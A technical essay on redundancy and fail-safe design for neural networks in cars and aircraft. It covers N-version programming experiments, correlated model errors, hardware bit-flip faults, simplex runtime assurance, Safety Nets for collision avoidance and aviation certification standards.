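One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different versions of a program. Airbus used it in the flight controls of the A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps find mistakes in the requirements.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson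 ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of these tests, eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

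About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot 180. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the specification.

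Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the programs were small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. One of the critics' later studies had found few identical faults, but nobody had tested whether its programs failed independently, and different faults can cause failures on the same input.

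The strongest part of the reply is that other researchers, including one of the critics, repeated the experiment and also found that the programs did not fail independently. Their NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs that four universities produced by a process close to the one the critics recommended. But all these programs were small and written by students, so the experiments do not establish how strongly failures are correlated in industrial software.

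*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. The programs varied in the agent, the language model behind it and the programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. The table compares the two experiments. The voting figure for the students' programs is calculated from how many programs failed together on each test.

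| | Students | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per million tests, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million tests, two out of three | 37 | 131 |

Voting reduced the students' failures by a factor of 19, but the agents' by only a factor of three. A majority can fail a test only if at least two programs fail it, which happened on just 429 of the agents' tests. Since the agents' groups still averaged 131 failures, many programs must have failed some of the same tests. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Still, 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures in a million tests.

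*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes to measure what share of the improvement expected from independent failures is achieved by voting. The share is about 95% when calculated from the students' average failure rates, even though voting left 37 failures per million tests and independence would have left only about one. A safety assessor who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

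### Why independent work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why even teams that never communicate produce versions that fail together. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input *x*, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. If two teams work independently, both of their versions fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs in the operational profile gives

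probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would equal the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, when one version fails, the input is more likely to be hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

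Suppose several networks decide whether there is a pedestrian in an image. On 2% of the images, each network has a 50% chance of being wrong, and on the rest they are always right. Each network therefore fails on 1% of all images. Two networks both fail on 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5% of images, not on the 0.01% that independence predicts. With three networks, the majority is wrong on half of the hard images:

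0.02 × (3 × 0.5² − 2 × 0.5³) = 0.01.

If three networks each misclassify the same 1% of images, voting among them also fails on 1% of images, as often as one network alone. When each network has a 1% error rate, the failure rate of the vote depends on how much their errors overlap.

| Where the networks go wrong | One fails | Two both fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image fools 1% of networks | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
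| 10% of images fool 10% of networks | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% of images fool 50% of networks | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% of images fool 80% of networks | 1% | 0.8% | 1.12% |
| 1% of images fool all networks | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Adding more networks does not solve the problem. A majority vote of 51 networks would almost always be right on images that 10% of networks misclassify, wrong half the time on images that half misclassify, and almost always wrong on images that 80% misclassify.

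According to the review, engineers can rarely measure how difficult an input is for a conventional program, because they would need many versions of the program. This is easier with neural networks, since engineers can train 20 with different random seeds and count how many get each test image wrong. But the count measures difficulty only for networks trained that way, and engineers want to know whether a different kind of network would tend to fail on the same images.

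Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions developed by two different methods, A and B:

probability that both fail = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the pair does better than independence predicts, but *Modelling software design diversity* finds no way to justify assuming one in a real application. The review also warns that a very different second method can be a poor choice if it produces much less reliable versions, and that in two-out-of-three systems, three different methods can even do worse than one.

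### How often different networks make the same errors

Several recent studies measured how similar the errors of separately trained models are. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found positive correlations between the errors of all the models it compared on tabular data. The errors of two neural networks were strongly correlated with each other and with those of a linear regression, a far simpler method. The paper's explanation is that differences between models hardly matter when the models share inputs that predict the outcome well.

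*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 language models and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, but one pair from different companies with no publicly known connection also agreed in 99.87% of such cases. A voter that compares the outputs of redundant networks cannot detect these errors, because the outputs match.

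More accurate models also shared more of their errors. This would be expected if better training removes errors on easy questions first and leaves those on hard ones. If the same holds for pedestrian detectors, improving each network will reduce its errors but increase the share it has in common with the others.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These correlations probably overstate the problem, because two forecasters who correctly give an event a 10% chance will both have a large error if it happens. A pedestrian is either in an image or not, so chance explains less of the correlation between networks' detection errors.

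### What different cameras and architectures gain

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied a task close to the pedestrian detector's. They drove a car through a simulated town and recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras, placed 30 centimetres apart. One arrangement used a single network to process images from several cameras, while the other used networks with different architectures to process images from the centre camera. An error could be a missed object or a false detection. The table gives the average share of objects and false detections on which every version was wrong.

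| Versions | One network, several cameras | Several networks, one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

A second architecture helped much more than a second camera. But if three versions had each been wrong 19.4% of the time independently, all three would have been wrong at once only 0.7% of the time. The scoring may also partly explain the camera results, because Nagao and Machida compared all detections with the objects visible from the centre camera, and an object appears in a slightly different place when seen from the side.

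How often two networks failed together depended on their architectures, but pairs from different families did not always overlap less. YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n were both wrong in 15.6% of cases, while FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong in 7.1%. The largest overlap, 15.8%, was between SSD and YOLOv5n, which belong to different families. Engineers therefore have to measure the overlap because they can't infer it from the names of the architectures.

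These shares are also a best case, because a system would reach them only if it always picked the right version when versions disagreed. Nagao and Machida tested practical voting rules using mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors (higher is better). A majority vote of three networks scored 0.560, but RetinaNet, the best of the five networks, scored 0.588 on its own. Four networks scored 0.609 when the rule accepted any object detected by at least two of them, but adding a fifth, weaker network lowered the score to 0.559.

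Engineers can also choose a rule for combining the networks' outputs that reduces the more dangerous kind of error. If a car brakes whenever any of its networks detects a pedestrian, it misses only pedestrians that all the networks miss, but it also brakes for every false detection. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) proposes a compromise that gives more weight to networks with higher confidence and better reliability. This helps when the networks disagree, but no combination rule can detect a pedestrian that all of them missed.

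### Different data and different sensors

Different training data should help when an error comes from a gap in one dataset. If only one team has images of people bending over prams, only the other team's network is likely to miss such a person for that reason. The teams gain less if they start from the same pretrained network, or if their labelers followed the same instructions and overlooked the same people. Different data also don't make a man in a dark coat easier to see against a dark wall, so both networks may still miss him.

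A different sensor can give a network easier input. A laser scanner emits its own light and measures distance, so darkness affects it much less than a camera. Engineers call the use of different physical principles functional diversity, and aircraft have long used it to measure speed and altitude. According to the review, this reduces shared physical failures but does not necessarily make design faults in the processing independent. A child behind a parked van is hidden from both the camera and the scanner, and thick fog affects both. If people label the scanner data by looking at the camera images, they can teach both networks to ignore the same pedestrians.

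Deliberate attacks are another shared cause of failure. Researchers have known since 2013 that an image altered to fool one network often fools others with different weights, so an attacker may not need access to the networks in the car. DeepXplore made steering networks disagree, so the effect is not universal, but an attacker would search for images that fool all the networks. The traffic-sign paper reports that its weighted voting can improve reliability under attack, but this does not show that voting would withstand an attacker who knew about all the networks and chose an image to fool them.

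### Random hardware faults

As with conventional software, identical copies protect against random hardware faults. Suppose each of three computers has a one in 100,000 chance per hour of a fault that makes its output wrong, and the system restores a faulty computer within the hour. If the faults are independent, the probability that two computers are wrong in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Engineers still have to prevent shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triple system.

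Identical copies have an advantage over different networks in detecting hardware faults. If the computers perform the same operations in the same order, their outputs should match exactly, so any difference reveals a fault. Different networks draw slightly different boxes around a pedestrian even when all of them work, so the voter has to allow some difference and may miss small faults.

The effect of a flipped bit in memory depends on its position. A computer commonly stores a weight in 32 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and 23 hold its digits. The table shows how a flipped bit changes a weight of 0.37.

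| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest digit bit | 0.37000003 |
| Sign bit | −0.37 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.185 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.3 × 10³⁸ |

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, simulated faults by fixing single bits at 0 or 1 in a small network that reads handwritten digits and in Tiny YOLO, an object detector. Tiny YOLO has about 565 million possible faults of this kind, so they tested a random sample of about 112,000. For the digit network, they called a fault unsafe if it changed the answer or shifted the confidence by more than 5%. For Tiny YOLO, they judged each fault by the number, labels and positions of the detected objects.

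All the unsafe faults were in exponent bits, which make up only eight of the 32 bits. Half of the possible faults change nothing, because they fix a bit at the value it already has, so at most about one in eight of the possible faults could be unsafe. The result is less certain for other inputs, because the researchers used only 37 images of digits and seven photographs. One photograph, of a group of horses, was much more sensitive to faults than the others, and with a fault in the first layer, the network detected a sheep.

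Faults can also affect activations, the numbers that a network computes from the image. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (2022), Laskar, Rahman and colleagues flipped single bits in the activations of 30 image classifiers to test whether hardware faults matter in networks that already make mistakes. Ordinary mistakes tend to be between similar categories, such as cats and dogs, and only around 5% were critical to safety. With injected faults, the probability of a safety-critical mistake rose to as much as 40%, and the classifiers labelled a man as a mushroom and a baby as a snail. The abstract reports an increase of up to fourfold, so the 5% and 40% figures probably come from different networks. Hardware faults are also much rarer than learned errors, so these figures do not show which is the greater risk overall.

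### The cost of protection

Running three copies of a network takes three times the computing power. Error-correcting memory adds less overhead. For a 32-bit number, seven extra bits are enough to correct any single flipped bit, which adds 22% to the memory. Ruospo and colleagues note that the extra circuits and power may still be too expensive for low-cost devices, and that radiation can flip several bits at once, which the memory can't correct. Error-correcting memory also protects only stored numbers, not the calculations.

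Engineers can save more memory by protecting only the most important bits. Storing all eight exponent bits three times adds 50% to the memory, more than error correction, but storing only the highest one three times adds 6%. If every weight in the network lies between −2 and 2, the highest exponent bit is always 0, so the program can set it back to 0 whenever it reads a weight. This takes no extra memory and prevents any single flipped bit from pushing a weight outside that range. Smaller changes are still possible, and engineers have to test whether the network tolerates them.

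Activations need a separate limit. The helicopter network's functions happen to provide one by clipping values to between 0 and 1, but a wrong value within that range still gets through. Other protection methods can slow a network down by up to 48% even when no fault occurs, according to earlier work that Laskar and colleagues cite. Engineers also have to repeat the fault tests for each network. Ruospo and colleagues found that results from one network do not apply to another, and warn that even updating the weights could change them.

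## How is a fail-safe built around a neural network?

Redundant networks still share many of their learned errors, so engineers also have to plan for when the network is wrong. A fail-safe brings a system into a safe state when part of it fails. This requires a way to detect the failure, a safe state to move to, and enough time to reach it.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A traditional railway signal meets these requirements easily. An electric current holds it at green, so if a wire breaks or the power fails, the signal falls to red. The loss of current both reveals the failure and triggers the safe response. Red is safe because it stops trains, and the signal changes almost at once.

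A car on a motorway is harder to stop safely. At 100 km/h, braking at 6 m/s², it needs 4.6 seconds and 64 metres to stop, and if it stops in a traffic lane, vehicles behind may still hit it. The hard shoulder is safer, but getting there may take half a minute, and the car has to steer and avoid other vehicles on the way. An airliner cannot stop in flight. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a safe area instead, though it still has to land before its fuel runs out.

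A system is fail-operational if it keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, for long enough to reach a safe state. Unlike railway signals, cars on motorways and aircraft in flight need to be fail-operational. If a neural network performs a function that must keep working, engineers need a second way to perform it, at least roughly, that does not fail on the same inputs.

### The simplex design

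The simplex design, or runtime assurance, backs up a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple one. The complex controller normally runs the system. The simple controller can take over and keep the system safe, although it may be slow or uncomfortable. Switching logic selects which of them is in control. Engineers verify the simple controller and the switching logic, so the system can be safe even if they can prove nothing about the network.

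Engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "keep the aircraft on the taxiway" into a neural network, but with a fail-safe they can trace it to the switching logic and the backup, which can be ordinary software. They can also retrain the network without repeating the safety proof, because the proof does not depend on the network.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it. The system's failure rate still depends on how often the backup has to take over from the network. If it takes over once in 100 hours and fails once in 1,000 takeovers, the system fails about once in 100,000 hours. To reach the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour with the same network, the backup could fail only once in 10 million takeovers.

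### When to switch

The logic has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Waiting until the system breaks a safety rule is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a network controls a car's speed, the backup brakes as hard as possible, and a truck is standing in the lane ahead at a distance *d*. The car's speed is *v*, the brakes take a time *t* to respond and then slow the car at a rate *a*. The backup can prevent a collision if

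v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ d.

The logic checks this condition only at intervals, and the network may accelerate before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to add a margin for the largest possible state change in one interval. The table gives the distances for a car at 72 km/h (20 m/s). The logic checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes respond after 0.3 seconds, and the network can accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s².

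| | Dry road (a = 6 m/s²) | Slippery road (a = 3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 33.3 m | 66.7 m |
| Distance before the brakes respond | 6.0 m | 6.0 m |
| Margin for one more interval under the network | 3.1 m | 4.1 m |
| Switch if the truck is closer than | 42.4 m | 76.8 m |

The accuracy of the calculation depends on the assumed braking. If the calculation uses dry-road braking but the road is slippery, a car that starts the backup manoeuvre 39.3 metres from the truck will hit it at about 51 km/h. Engineers can assume the weakest braking in the operational design domain, but then the backup will often intervene much earlier than necessary.

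With several moving vehicles, a single formula is not enough. Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, but this may be impractical for a complicated system. Alternatively, the computer can predict the result of the backup manoeuvre during operation. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates all the states that a car and an opposing vehicle could each reach in a short time. The backup takes over if the car's reachable states overlap with an obstacle or with the other vehicle's reachable states. Hobbs and colleagues add that a short prediction proves lasting safety only if it ends in a state that stays safe, such as standing still. Longer predictions reach more such states but are more sensitive to errors in the measurements and the model.

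Sometimes the only good backup controller is itself too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one case study, groups of F-16 fighter aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

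Engineers also have to decide whether the network gets control back after the backup takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional design. It presents a version that returns control to the network and retrains it during operation to make it safer. If control returns as soon as the state is safe again, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which can wear out mechanical parts. A separate condition for returning control, such as a minimum time under the backup, prevents this.

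### Tests in aircraft

The strongest evidence from operational use comes from a system that supervises human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

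*Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The switching logic does not depend on why the aircraft is diving, so the same design could supervise a neural network. But detection is unusually easy for Auto GCAS, because the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance.

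Networks have also flown a modified F-16, the X-62A. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, and safety pilots on board could disengage the network. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the pilots did not have to use the safety switch. This is encouraging, but estimating a failure rate would also require knowing the number of hours flown. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of drones with a monitor that runs independently of the autopilot and can start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot.

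*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a Collins Aerospace presentation, describes a demonstration that deliberately used bad networks. One network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centreline. The developers trained it only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors estimated the same distance using GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing, and the system slowed or stopped the aircraft when necessary to keep it safe. A later presentation, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with a test aircraft, a network, a backup planner and logic that chose between their plans. It also included an intentionally defective network. Neither presentation gives rates of missed errors or unnecessary interventions, so the demonstrations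 show that the design can work but not how reliably.

### Safety Nets

For some functions, engineers can find all of a network's relevant errors before installing it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), does this for collision avoidance. In the ACAS X family of systems, designers calculate the best advisory for each point on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and times, and store the results in a lookup table. The table for the real system needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong.

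A Safety Net corrects the entries that the network gets wrong. The full table serves as the specification because it gives the required advisory for every grid point. Engineers train the network on the whole table, run it at every point and store the correct advisory for each mismatch in a second, smaller table. In flight, the program rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the small table. If the point is there, the program uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer. The small table acts as both the monitor and the backup, and it catches every error at the grid points.

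The engineers do not need separate test data, because the network will never process an input outside the grid. The network is meant to memorise its training data, which is a weakness in most networks. The network in the aircraft must give exactly the same advisories as the one the engineers checked, because the small table has no correction for an advisory changed by a difference in rounding.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems. One gives horizontal advisories to turn, and the other vertical advisories to climb or descend. The last row of the table, the number of mismatches, and the total number of grid points are calculated from the numbers they reported.

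| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mismatches in the small table | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the small table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
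| Plain table with one byte per grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with a 4 GiB table and report reductions by factors of about 860 and 18. That table belongs to the real system, which covers far more situations than these simplified grids. For each system, a plain table of the correct advisories at the same grid points would be smaller than the Safety Net. The vertical system is so large mainly because each mismatch takes up about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce it to about 20 MiB, smaller than its plain table. The horizontal networks alone are larger than their plain table.

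The method may save more memory at full scale, where a single part of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 53,792. But the network would have to learn a more complicated function, and Christensen and colleagues caution against using their sizes as estimates for a real system. The method is fast enough, since an advisory takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation and the system needs only one per second.

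### Grid points and regions

The guarantee of 100% correct advisories applies to the grid points, while real aircraft are almost always between them. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an aircraft 20,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of nearly 1,600 feet. The Safety Net will give the correct advisory for the rounded position, but that advisory may not be the best one for the actual position. The original systems avoid some of this error by interpolating between the scores at neighbouring points.

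Damour and colleagues, who introduced Safety Nets in 2021, used proofs over regions instead. According to Christensen and colleagues, they divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. Where the verifiers could not confirm this, the small table covered the whole box. These proofs also hold between grid points, so the program need not round the input. But they were harder to obtain, and Damour and colleagues restricted them to one fixed speed for each aircraft and a time of zero until the closest approach. Checking a grid point takes only one run of the network, so Christensen and colleagues could check every grid point in both systems, though only the grid points.

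Either method shows only that the system matches the table, so a Safety Net will reproduce any bad advisory that the table contains.

### Why this does not work for perception

Engineers use neural networks for perception because they cannot list the correct output for every camera image. In collision avoidance, they already had a table of correct outputs and used a network to save memory.

The simplex design has a related problem. The braking condition works only if the logic receives the correct distance to the obstacle. If this distance comes from the pedestrian detector and the detector misses a man in the road, the logic uses the distance to whatever is behind him. The car then appears to have enough room to stop, so the logic leaves the network in control. A verified backup doesn't protect against bad decisions caused by wrong information about the road.

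Engineers would therefore need an independent and inexpensive way to find out what is in front of the car. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for a taxiing aircraft, because GPS can measure its distance from a painted line whose position they know. Pedestrians' positions aren't known in advance, so a checker that could find every pedestrian would have to solve the same problem as the detector. If engineers could verify such a checker, they could install it instead of the detector.

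### Partial checkers

Engineers can still build checkers that catch some perception errors.

| Checker | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A detected pedestrian who vanishes or jumps several metres between two images | A pedestrian whom the network never detected |
| Laser scanner (lidar) against camera | A solid object in the lane where the camera network reports an empty road | A child hidden behind a van; objects in thick fog |
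| Map | A detected lane that runs through a building; a missing traffic light | Anything that moves, and changes since the last survey |

Physical limits are the easiest to check. At 30 images per second, someone running at 5 m/s moves only 17 centimetres between images, so a jump of three metres must be an error. If a pedestrian disappears from the network's output, the checker can keep them in memory for a second or two while the car slows down. But this check can't catch consistent errors, such as a pedestrian whom the network misses in every image.

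The comparison with a laser scanner is more powerful because the checker only has to find solid objects within the car's stopping distance, not recognise pedestrians. Engineers can specify this task in terms of measured distances, and conventional software can perform it. The specification still needs a minimum object size. If the scanner's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, only about three of them fall across a person half a metre wide at a distance of 50 metres. Requiring five beams to hit an object would miss this person, but requiring only one would make the car brake for spray and drifting leaves.

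A rule about solid objects in the lane also does not cover a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road. To slow down in time, the car has to recognise the child and predict what she will do, which again requires a network. The checker limits the consequences of some missed detections but cannot take over the whole task.

Maps help most with fixed objects. They are least reliable where lanes and signs have recently changed, such as in construction zones, and the network is also likely to encounter unfamiliar scenes there. If the network's output conflicts with the map, the car may not be able to determine which is wrong, but it can slow down either way.

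### The cost of a false activation

A fail-safe can also cause accidents by acting when nothing is wrong. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes fully for a shadow while another car is following 15 metres behind. If the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, she will hit the first car at about 30 km/h. A monitor that raises thousands of false alarms per hour therefore cannot control the brakes directly.

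The developers of Auto GCAS made doing no harm their first priority, not interfering with the pilot their second, and preventing collisions their third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. To find out when an intervention becomes a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would be too late.

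Auto GCAS can intervene this late because it has precise data and a predictable manoeuvre. A perception monitor must decide on much weaker evidence. The right balance also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For lift doors, Hobbs and colleagues accept more false alarms, because failing to notice a person in the doorway is worse than opening the doors unnecessarily.

A gentler first response makes false alarms less disruptive. Cofer's taxiing aircraft could slow down before it had to stop, which shortened its stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Hobbs and colleagues describe methods that change the main controller's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching to a separate backup. But a gentle response has to begin earlier. From 72 km/h, a car that slows by 2 m/s every second needs 100 metres to stop, compared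 with 33 metres under full braking. At the longer distance, a pedestrian is smaller in the image and the evidence for an alarm is usually weaker.

### A human as the fallback

Many designs hand control to a person when the automation fails. Bacciu, Carta and colleagues, in *Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe automated cars that ask the driver to take over after a failure or when they leave their operational design domain. They compare the driver to an airline passenger next to an emergency exit, who must be physically able to help.

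A driver needs time to take over. If looking up, understanding the situation and acting takes five seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in that time, more than twice its stopping distance. The automation has to keep the car safe during those seconds even though it has just failed, so a car with a human fallback still has to be fail-operational for a short time. A handover can work when snow begins to fall, but there is too little time for one when a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead.

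The car also has to detect when the driver must take over. If a detector confidently misses a pedestrian, nothing triggers a takeover request, so only a driver who is already watching the road could intervene. Better networks make intervening harder because drivers get less practice. If a network requires intervention once in 1,000 hours, someone who drives for an hour a day will have to intervene about once every three years.

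Bacciu and colleagues suggest checking the driver's condition. In their example, a neural network estimates stress from signals such as heart rate, and the car allows a faster driving mode only if the driver is alert and relaxed. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car should give a stronger warning or restrict how it drives. The network is used only to choose between driving modes, but its errors can still affect safety. If it misclassifies an exhausted driver as relaxed, the car will rely on someone who is unfit to take over.

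Remote assistants do not have to watch the road all day, but they depend on the information and questions the car sends them. The Waymo car that passed a school bus after an assistant's wrong answer had already stopped in a safe state. Engineers could prevent human answers from making a car less cautious. That car would then have waited for the bus, but nobody could tell a car to move on after a false alarm.

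## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

In the United States, a manufacturer can put a car with a neural network on the road without federal approval, and the regulator steps in if the car is found defective, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. An aircraft needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, so aviation regulators have had to decide in advance what evidence could replace the missing trace from requirements to weights.

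### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with the left side running down from the requirements to the code and the right side running up through the tests of each level. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops camera systems for pilots, adapted the V to neural networks, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). They added a second V for the data and the training, forming a W.

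EASA calls the work in the second V learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's definition, which closely follows the one for development assurance. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The network must also meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise to new data and be robust. The words about performance, which are not in the definition of development assurance, allow a network to get some inputs wrong as long as the developers have said how many.

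The table applies the process to a network that detects other aircraft in camera images.

| Step | What developers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The operational design domain and the performance that the aircraft needs | Detect a light aircraft at 3 km in daylight and clear air |
| Data management | The data are complete, representative and correctly labelled | Enough images with a low sun or with hills behind the other aircraft |
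| Training | A record of the architecture, settings, metrics and training software | Another team could repeat the training |
| Verification of the trained network | Performance on independent data, a limit on how much worse it could be on new data, and robustness | Test flights that nobody used for training |
| Implementation | Converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it | Both versions give the same output for the same images |
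| Verification of the installed network | It meets the requirements on the real hardware | Tests on the aircraft's own computer |

A record that connects each version of the network to its raw data, its training run and the installed file replaces the code trace. Like the traces that Aravantinos and Diehl proposed, this record doesn't show whether the weights are right. Developers must show that in the fourth step, where EASA asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds", but the known bounds for large networks are too loose to be of much use here. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine such analysis with extensive testing, and in practice the testing will probably supply most of the evidence.

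EASA first published these objectives in a concept paper, which has no legal force. EASA describes the paper's second issue, from 2024, as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But the agency can make the objectives binding on a particular project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), an EASA special condition for small aircraft, requires an applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue. EASA wrote it after applicants proposed to build neural networks into their systems.

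The agency also limits how much can depend on a network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially accept only networks that developers train on labelled data before installation, and none at software levels A or B. Developers can't claim a lower level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

### The draft industry standard

EUROCAE is writing ED-324 together with SAE International, an American standards body that will publish the same text as ARP6983. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, the first issue covers only supervised learning. Developers cannot use it for networks that continue to learn in service, or where the safety assessment gives a level above C or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems (AL 3 and SWAL 2).

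Level C corresponds to a major failure condition, so a network whose failure could kill someone is out of scope. By the same logic, a pedestrian detector that a car relies on to brake would also be out of scope.

The committee takes a "performance-based" approach, in which safety depends on performance thresholds and on which errors are acceptable. It also treats the installed network as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect. These positions are consistent only if "correct" means that the network meets its threshold, even though it gets some images wrong. A DO-178C reviewer would not accept a 98% test pass rate as evidence that the spoiler function is correct.

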